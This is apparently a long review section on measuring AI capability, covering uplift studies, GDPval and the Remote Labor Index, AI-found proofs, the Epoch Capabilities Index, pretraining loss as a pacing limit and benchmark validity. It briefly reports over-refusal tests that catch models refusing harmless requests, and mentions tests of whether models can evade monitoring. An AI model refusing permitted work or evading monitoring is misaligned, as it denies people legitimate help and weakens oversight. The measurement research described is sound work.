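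METR has since tried several substitutes, which measure different things. METR (2026) used 5,305 records of its own staff working with an AI coding program to estimate that seven people were completing tasks about 1.5 to 13 times faster. Another AI estimated how long the work would have taken without help, and the records include only jobs that people had chosen to give to the AI. In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median estimates were a threefold increase in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of the work. The distinction is useful because a person with AI may quickly build something that wasn't worth building before. METR's own employees, who knew how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

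The most recent attempt is METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody has to work without AI in this design, which solves the problem of the second trial. But it can't show how much AI helps compared with no AI, and its single fixed task and numerical score make it close to a benchmark with human participants.

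METR again relied on benchmarks when it spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Even with internal data and interviews, METR measured progress largely on tasks with clear answers. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning.

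Records that companies already keep avoid some of these difficulties. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million events, including code changes, task lists and calendar entries, at 718 firms that had adopted AI coding tools at different times. They found that the tools made programmers more productive at coding, but the firms' software output rose by less. With AI agents, code waited longer for review and reviewers asked for revisions more often. A coding benchmark couldn't have revealed this, because it doesn't involve waiting for colleagues. The study's weakness is that firms chose when to adopt the tools, and early adopters may also have been changing in other ways.

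### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. In one task, the model is the sound technician for a touring band and has to draw a one-page stage plan with the right microphones and monitors for five musicians. Human experts compare the model's work with a professional's and judge which is better or whether they are equally good. OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks.

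At first the professionals were ahead. CoinGeek reported that the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or drew 47% of comparisons, while OpenAI's GPT-5 won or drew 38.8%. By December 2025 GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%, a figure Arora (2025) examines in *GDPVAL*. Counting draws this way slightly overstates the model's performance. If a model and a professional were equally good and drew 12% of the time, each would win 44%, so the model would score 56% rather than 50%.

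The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, gives a very different picture. It consists of 240 projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, such as redesigning an engagement ring around a new stone or animating a one-minute advertisement for a tree-care company. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Trained judges compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. Each project is decided by a majority of three judges, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. All but ten of the projects are secret.

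When the Remote Labor Index appeared, the best AI completed 2.5% of its projects. GPT-5.2 later got the same score, although it had won or drawn 70.9% of its comparisons on GDPval. Both tests compare an AI's work with a professional's, so the gap must come mainly from the choice of work. GDPval draws on many office jobs that produce a document or a spreadsheet, while the Remote Labor Index includes a lot of video, architecture and 3D design. Someone who saw only one of the scores would have badly misjudged what the model could do for a business.

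Fable 5 now holds the record on the Remote Labor Index with 15.8%, ahead of Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 with 6.3%. The ranking doesn't yet include models from the autumn of 2026. Fable 5's score represents 38 of 240 projects, which gives a margin of error of four to five percentage points if we treat the projects as a random sample of such work. Better models explain only part of the rise in scores. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes new tools for the AI agents, including a second agent that criticises the work before submission. The spending limit has also risen from $30 per project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5.

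Judging this work is slow, so the organisers built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with the human results on older models. It then gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, nearly three times what people gave it, and Opus 4.8 18.8%. A judge has to open the files in professional software and look closely. GPT-5.5, for example, had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, much as rankings on new versions of ImageNet and CALVIN stayed similar although the scores changed.

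GDPval has partly become a conventional leaderboard. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the testing company Artificial Analysis runs new models on the 220 public tasks, and a panel of judges compares the models' work with each other's. In its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866 points, but the margins of error of the top six entries overlap. The scale sets a DeepSeek model at 1,600 points, so Opus 5.5 should beat that model about 82% of the time, but the score doesn't measure how often it would beat a human sound technician.

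A new model can score lower than its predecessor on one test of office work and higher on another. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower than its predecessor on an earlier version of this ranking but about 90 points higher on a test of long office projects, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). It took about half as many steps per GDPval task as its predecessor, so it may have stopped too soon.

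Both of these are benchmarks, and they suit their purpose better than exam questions do, because a finished floor plan is closer to what a client pays for. But the Remote Labor Index excludes any job that involves talking to the client, and no one uses the work produced in either test. METR's first two trials and Chen and Stratton's records cover actual work.

### Proofs and a broken signature scheme

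Some results need neither a benchmark nor a panel of judges, because anyone with the right knowledge can check them. In 2026 AI produced several in mathematics. One is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns a list of polynomial formulas, $F$, that turns one point into another. The conjecture said that if a certain quantity calculated from the formulas, the Jacobian determinant, is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another list of polynomials can always undo $F$. To refute it, someone only has to exhibit formulas and two points for which

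$$\det J_F = c \neq 0, \qquad F(p) = F(q), \qquad p \neq q$$

since nothing can undo $F$ if it sends two points to the same place. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted in July that the example, which came from the AI model Fable, was extremely quick to verify and very unlikely to turn up through brute force.

Longer proofs need more help to check. In September OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* A proof-checking program had confirmed it. Such a program accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so it doesn't matter whether the author was a person or an AI, or had a commercial interest in the result. People still have to check that the formal statement means what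 they intend, but this is far easier than reading the whole proof.

Another case came from cryptography in July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described how its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that experts had reviewed for two years without breaking. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys in bits, so a key meant to withstand $2^{128}$ steps would withstand only about $2^{64}$. The search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers had more reason than anyone to find a mistake in the attack, and they withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

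As with other unsolved problems, contamination in its usual form isn't a concern here. But each result is a single success, like Stanley's drive across the desert, so it is weak evidence of reliability. Companies choose which results to announce, and we rarely learn how many other problems they tried. The Navier–Stokes proof took about 10,000 AI agents 88 hours, or about a century of work for a single agent. Credit can also be hard to settle. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

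Open problems have also begun to serve as benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, and presents two new results about gaps between prime numbers on the same page. When scores are that close to the maximum, solving an open problem is one of the few ways left to show that a model is better.

In September, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, perhaps the most famous prize in mathematics, objected to AI companies' race to solve famous problems as a benchmark. In a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solutions are only a proxy for the understanding that mathematicians want, and that the race harms the subject. This is another example of Goodhart's law, even though the test can be marked perfectly. A checked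 proof leaves no doubt that the theorem is true, but it may not give mathematicians an idea they can use elsewhere.

I think the medallists are right that a solved problem is a poor measure of progress in mathematics, but it is still good evidence about the model.

### Are language models tested less on real work?

Evidence from real use is not generally stronger for robots and vision systems than for language models, although people often assume it is. More evidence has been published about how language models affect programmers than about how often warehouse robots drop things, and robots that do general housework have hardly any record of real use. The best-known test of face recognition uses stored photographs. The Swedish trial provides better evidence than anything available for language models, but it is exceptional in its own field too.

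A narrower version of the claim is more convincing. A hospital can learn most of what it needs to know about the Swedish program from a single large trial, but a trial with programmers gives a law firm very little information about a general language model.

The length of trials makes the problem worse. The first women joined the Swedish trial in April 2021, and the main result appeared in January 2026. The top 15 entries in Artificial Analysis' GDPval ranking include five Anthropic models released between July and November 2026. If a language model were tested in a trial that took nearly five years, nobody would still be using it when the results came out. A developer can run a benchmark on the day the model is finished.

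## Statistical studies of general capability

Running ten benchmarks on a new model produces ten scores, but most readers want to know whether the model is better overall. Averaging the scores only works if rival models took the same tests, and company announcements have few tests in common. Averaging also fails over long periods. GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, and recent models would all get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019, so neither test can measure how much models have improved since GPT-2.

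### One scale for models and tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get around both problems by estimating the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together. Most of the team worked at Epoch AI, and Google DeepMind paid for the research. Their method resembles item response theory, which examiners use to work out how able students are and how hard the questions are from the same set of answers. The predicted score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

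$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's ability and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model should score 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores rise with ability. It is steep if the questions are all about equally hard.

For a small example, take an easy test and a hard test, both with a slope of 2, and set the easy test's difficulty at 0. Model A takes both, and scores 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. Turning the formula around gives the distance between a model and a test from the score $s$:

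$$C_m - D_b = \frac{1}{\alpha_b}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

The distance is about 1 for the easy test and −1 for the hard one. Model A therefore has an ability of 1, and the hard test has a difficulty of 2. Model B has taken only the hard test and scored 27%, so its ability is half a unit below that test's difficulty, at 1.5. B is therefore the better model, although its score is far lower than the 88% A scored on the easy test. The formula also predicts that B would score 95% on the easy test.

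This works only because A has scores on both tests. If A had a score on only the easy test, nobody could tell whether B was a good model on a hard test or a poor model on an easy one. Ho and colleagues therefore left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. This left 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A program started every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them all to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty for extreme values. Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the team fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0. They also fixed its slope at 1.

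On this scale GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. These numbers are meaningful only relative to one another. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a public version that Epoch AI keeps up to date, rescales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test.

One number per model describes the scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models. But it underestimated some Claude models on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, and overestimated several of them on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of much the same data that found a second dimension, which its author called "Claudiness". Models that are good at coding and poor at vision and mathematics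 score high on it.

### An estimate of algorithmic progress

A long series of ability scores also lets researchers ask how much progress came from better methods and how much from more computing power. Ho and colleagues assume that

$$C_m = k\ln F_m + b_m$$

where $F_m$ is the amount of computation used in training, $k$ is the benefit from adding more, and $b_m$ is the quality of the methods.

To find $k$, they needed models that differed in size and little else. They used three families from Meta (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), with four models in each, and got an average of 0.168. Ten times as much computation therefore raises ability by about 0.39 units. Among the leading models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. With methods that much better, a developer can reach the same ability with less computation, by a factor of

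$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

This calculation produces the estimate that training becomes about six times more efficient each year. The estimate is very uncertain because $k$ appears in an exponent. Using only Llama 2 gives a factor of 4, using only Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. The calculation also assumes that a value of $k$ estimated from one company's models applies to everyone else's.

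Another problem is that $b$ includes anything that raises scores without more computation, such as practice on the type of question in the test. Newer models lost most of their advantage on MMLU and GSM8K once older models had the same practice, so some of the sixfold gain may come from better preparation for tests.

The same doubt applies to an apparent acceleration in AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete also began rising 40% faster that year. But both measures consist largely of problems with checkable answers, and the speed-up roughly coincided with reasoning models, which developers train heavily on such problems. The agreement between the measures is therefore weaker evidence of a general acceleration than it would otherwise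 be. The statistical method also found an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

### How Anthropic measures capability

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He proposed that laboratories use loss to limit how fast they advance until they can monitor their models better. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he published Anthropic's figures and argued against relying on loss alone.

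Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text. The standard measure of loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. Researchers measure it on text kept out of training. The figure has no maximum score to bump against and needs no exam questions, so it avoids some of the usual troubles of benchmarks.

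Anthropic's other measure is the AECI, its own version of the Epoch index. The table gives both measures for several models, using figures from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press report on Kaplan's article. The two companies measured loss on different text, so loss figures are comparable only within the same company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
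| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but o3's AECI score is 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Pretraining loss can't reflect the effects of that stage. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 has the higher AECI score.

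Kaplan is clearly right that loss misses something. But the argument depends on the AECI being an accurate measure of capability, and reinforcement learning often uses the kinds of problem that benchmarks contain. Part of those 22 points could come from practice that wouldn't help with other work. The two measures disagree, and only evidence from outside both could show how much of the difference is general ability.

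They also disagree about how fast models are improving. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. According to 机器之心, METR found no comparable acceleration in the capability index. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so the loss figures may partly reflect progress on one kind of text.

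Kaplan also raises an unusual form of Goodhart's law. Companies normally want their scores to look good, but a company facing a limit on loss would want its loss to look bad. It could make its loss look bad cheaply, for example by changing the last part of pretraining, because customers don't buy a model for its loss. To make its AECI look bad, it would have to sell a worse product or lie. Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

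### How weights can reverse a ranking

Anyone who combines scores has to decide how much each one counts. Suppose model X scores 90% on a coding test and 60% on an image test, while model Y scores 76% and 78%. With equal weights, Y leads by 77 to 75. If coding counts for two thirds, X leads by 80 to 76.7. With a weight of $w$ on coding, the models tie when

$$90w + 60(1-w) = 76w + 78(1-w)$$

which gives $w = 0.5625$. Nothing about the models changes at that point, and there is no statistical reason to prefer 50% to 60%. The right weight depends on what the reader needs. If one model were better on both tests, no choice of weights could reverse the order, so a ranking is safest where a model leads almost everywhere.

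Organisers can shift the weights without meaning to. If they add a second coding test on which each model scores the same as on the first, and take a plain average of the three tests, coding counts for two thirds and X wins. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones effectively doubles its weight in their method.

Their formula also implicitly weights the tests. For a given slope, a small improvement in ability moves a score near 50% about five times as much as a score near 95%, so tests of middling difficulty have the most influence on a model's place. This is sensible, because a nearly perfect score gives little information about a model's ability, but it also means that a strong model's place depends on the few tests that are still hard for it.

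Anthropic described the same problem in the system card it published with Claude Mythos Preview. The AECI drew on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few of those benchmarks were hard enough for the new model, so the margin of error on its score was large. Anthropic estimated the margins by recalculating the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. It said that its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, and that a different reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker.

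This matters when one company's index ranks its competitors. Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on the AECI and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration but tested OpenAI's models in their public versions, and it chose most of the benchmarks to track its own work. Nothing suggests that it chose them to favor its own models, but a three-point lead is small enough that another reasonable set of tests might reverse it. Outsiders can't check because they don't have the internal scores.

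### Why scores rise together

A single scale fits the scores because models that do well on one test usually do well on others. A shared ability is the obvious explanation, but other causes would produce the same correlation.

Scores on different tests can rise together because of scale. Larger language models tend to be better at both law questions and arithmetic, even if the two skills have nothing in common. Similarly, among children aged five to fifteen, those with bigger feet tend to read better because they are older and have had more schooling. Models also learn from much the same web text, and if a scrape contains the answers to several tests, it will raise all of those scores. A company that prepares its models for one well-known test probably prepares them for the rest.

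Researchers can partly test the effect of scale by asking what correlation is left among models of the same size. If $r_{xy}$ is the correlation between two tests, and $r_{xz}$ and $r_{yz}$ are their correlations with training computation, the remaining correlation is

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.8. If each has a correlation of 0.9 with computation, the correlation between the tests after controlling for computation is −0.05, so computation accounts for essentially all of it. If each has a correlation of only 0.6 with computation, 0.69 remains. Even the first result wouldn't disprove a shared ability, because more computation may produce that ability. The calculation is also hard to do in practice because companies rarely publish how much computation they used. Anthropic says outsiders have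 generally overestimated the figure for Claude.

Experiments can separate the explanations better than correlations. New questions remove the effect of leaked answers, and giving every model the same practice removes most of the advantage of earlier preparation. Researchers can also train a model for one test and check whether its scores on unrelated tests rise, as they should if the training improved a general ability. In the arena audit, training on arena conversations improved a small Cohere model's results on arena-style questions but not on MMLU, though broader training may carry over better to other tests.

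### What 56 benchmarks had in common

In psychology, tests have convergent validity if those meant to measure the same thing agree, and discriminant validity if they agree less with tests of something else. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked for both in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*.

The researchers ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, using up to 1,000 questions from each. They grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured. Seventeen covered four capabilities: reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation. The other 39 covered seven safety topics, such as bias and refusal of harmful requests. The researchers dropped eight benchmarks that were saturated or gave unreliable scores because of how models formatted their answers, then calculated the rank correlation between every remaining pair.

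They also hid 20% of the results for individual answers in each suitable pair of benchmarks and tried to predict them from the rest. They first assumed that each model had one ability for both benchmarks, then that it had a separate ability for each. If separate abilities predict the hidden results much better, the benchmarks probably measure different things. The prediction score runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction.

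Tests of the same capability agreed well, but tests of different capabilities often agreed just as well, with the exception of summarisation. Using two abilities instead of one improved predictions by 0.016 for a pair of reasoning tests and by 0.011 for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test. By this measure, two reasoning tests were no more alike than a reasoning test and a knowledge test. A company that reports separate scores for "reasoning" and "knowledge" may therefore be measuring nearly the same thing with both.

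Many correlations between safety benchmarks with the same label, whether bias, refusal or unsafe content detection, were close to zero or negative. A word like "bias" can cover several unrelated faults, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that these tests are badly made. But a good score on one bias test is poor evidence of how a model will score on another.

Over-refusal tests, which check whether a model refuses harmless requests, were more successful. Their designers wanted to catch models that are too cautious, and models that did well on refusal tests tended to do worse on over-refusal tests. Modeling separate abilities improved predictions by 0.062 for pairs of refusal and over-refusal tests, more than for any other combination.

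Some tests seem to measure something other than what they are named for. BBQ, a bias test, describes two people, then asks a question that the description doesn't answer, such as which of two gym-goers, a man and a woman, is strong. The right response is that there isn't enough information. A biased model may pick the man, but so may a model that reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ's accuracy score were closer to those on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Companies often report this score as their only bias result for a new model, so an improvement may just mean that the model reasons better.

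The way tests are marked also strongly affected how well their results agreed. Benchmarks that use another language model to judge free-form answers tended to agree with one another, whatever they were supposed to measure. When Desai and colleagues sorted tests by whether they used such a judge, a shared marking method predicted agreement, but a shared subject did not. When they divided the tests more finely, into three formats, both format and subject mattered, but format was about twice as important. Similar marking is therefore another reason scores can rise together without a shared ability.

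The capability results may partly reflect the choice of models. Those with published sizes ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and almost any sensible test will rank the largest above the smallest. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove this general dimension before comparing tests. They repeated the analysis separately for models from before and after October 2024, with similar results. But a study of such varied models can't show whether reasoning and knowledge differ separately among the ten best, which someone choosing among those models needs to know.

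### Can a finite set of tests stand for everything?

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argued in 2021 that no benchmark, however broad, can measure general ability. Their paper, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, takes its title from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. He walks through several rooms of oddly grouped objects, then opens a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

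Raji and colleagues start from the fact that every dataset is a limited collection that particular people made from particular sources. ImageNet has so many kinds of dog because of how its makers chose their categories, not because dogs make up that much of what people see. Yet researchers treated ImageNet as a general test of vision and GLUE as a general test of language understanding. Adding tasks makes a collection larger, but there is no list of all tasks from which to draw a fair sample. Raji and colleagues object to treating a high score on a mixed collection as a step towards general intelligence, but they accept benchmarks for specific, clearly described jobs. They recommend using other methods alongside benchmarks, such as audits and the study of errors.

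Epoch AI chooses benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. These criteria are reasonable, but the benchmarks they select are not a random sample of any population.

The best reply is that a measure can be useful without being representative, provided it predicts results on tasks that played no part in making it. Ho and colleagues have some evidence of this. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. METR's tasks weren't among the 38 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models that had both measures to fit the formula

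$$\text{time horizon in minutes} = e^{3.69\,C_m - 4.58}$$

and checked it on the rest. It gives about 7 minutes for GPT-4o and three hours for GPT-5. The scale accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Of the 18 single benchmarks with enough data, the median managed 62%, and SWE-Bench Verified was worse than useless as a predictor, although it too tests programming. FrontierMath reached 97%, but with only about ten models.

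Scores on many narrow benchmarks can therefore help predict performance on a test that none of them contains. The result is weaker than the 85% figure suggests, because the models came out over several years in which nearly everything about them improved. A model's release date alone might have predicted its time horizon quite well. The result would be more convincing if the scale could predict which of two models released in the same month would do better. METR's tasks also resemble many of the benchmarks, because a model does them on a computer and a program can usually mark the result.

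Predictions get worse as the work becomes less like the tests. GPT-5.2 did well on GDPval's office tasks but very badly on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. General models sometimes succeeded at controlling robots, which is a sign of broad ability, but they still failed most of the time. There may not yet be a single scale for specialised robot policies, since their ranking changed so much from one robot to another.

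Raji and colleagues wrote before any such scale existed, and its predictions are a partial answer to their criticism. A shared ability that can be estimated from 38 tests and used to forecast a 39th is more than an arbitrary average. But each successful forecast is evidence only about the kind of task that was checked. A fairer trial of the scale would be to publish its predictions for a very different benchmark before anyone has run the models on it, and then compare their accuracy with that of predictions based on release date alone.
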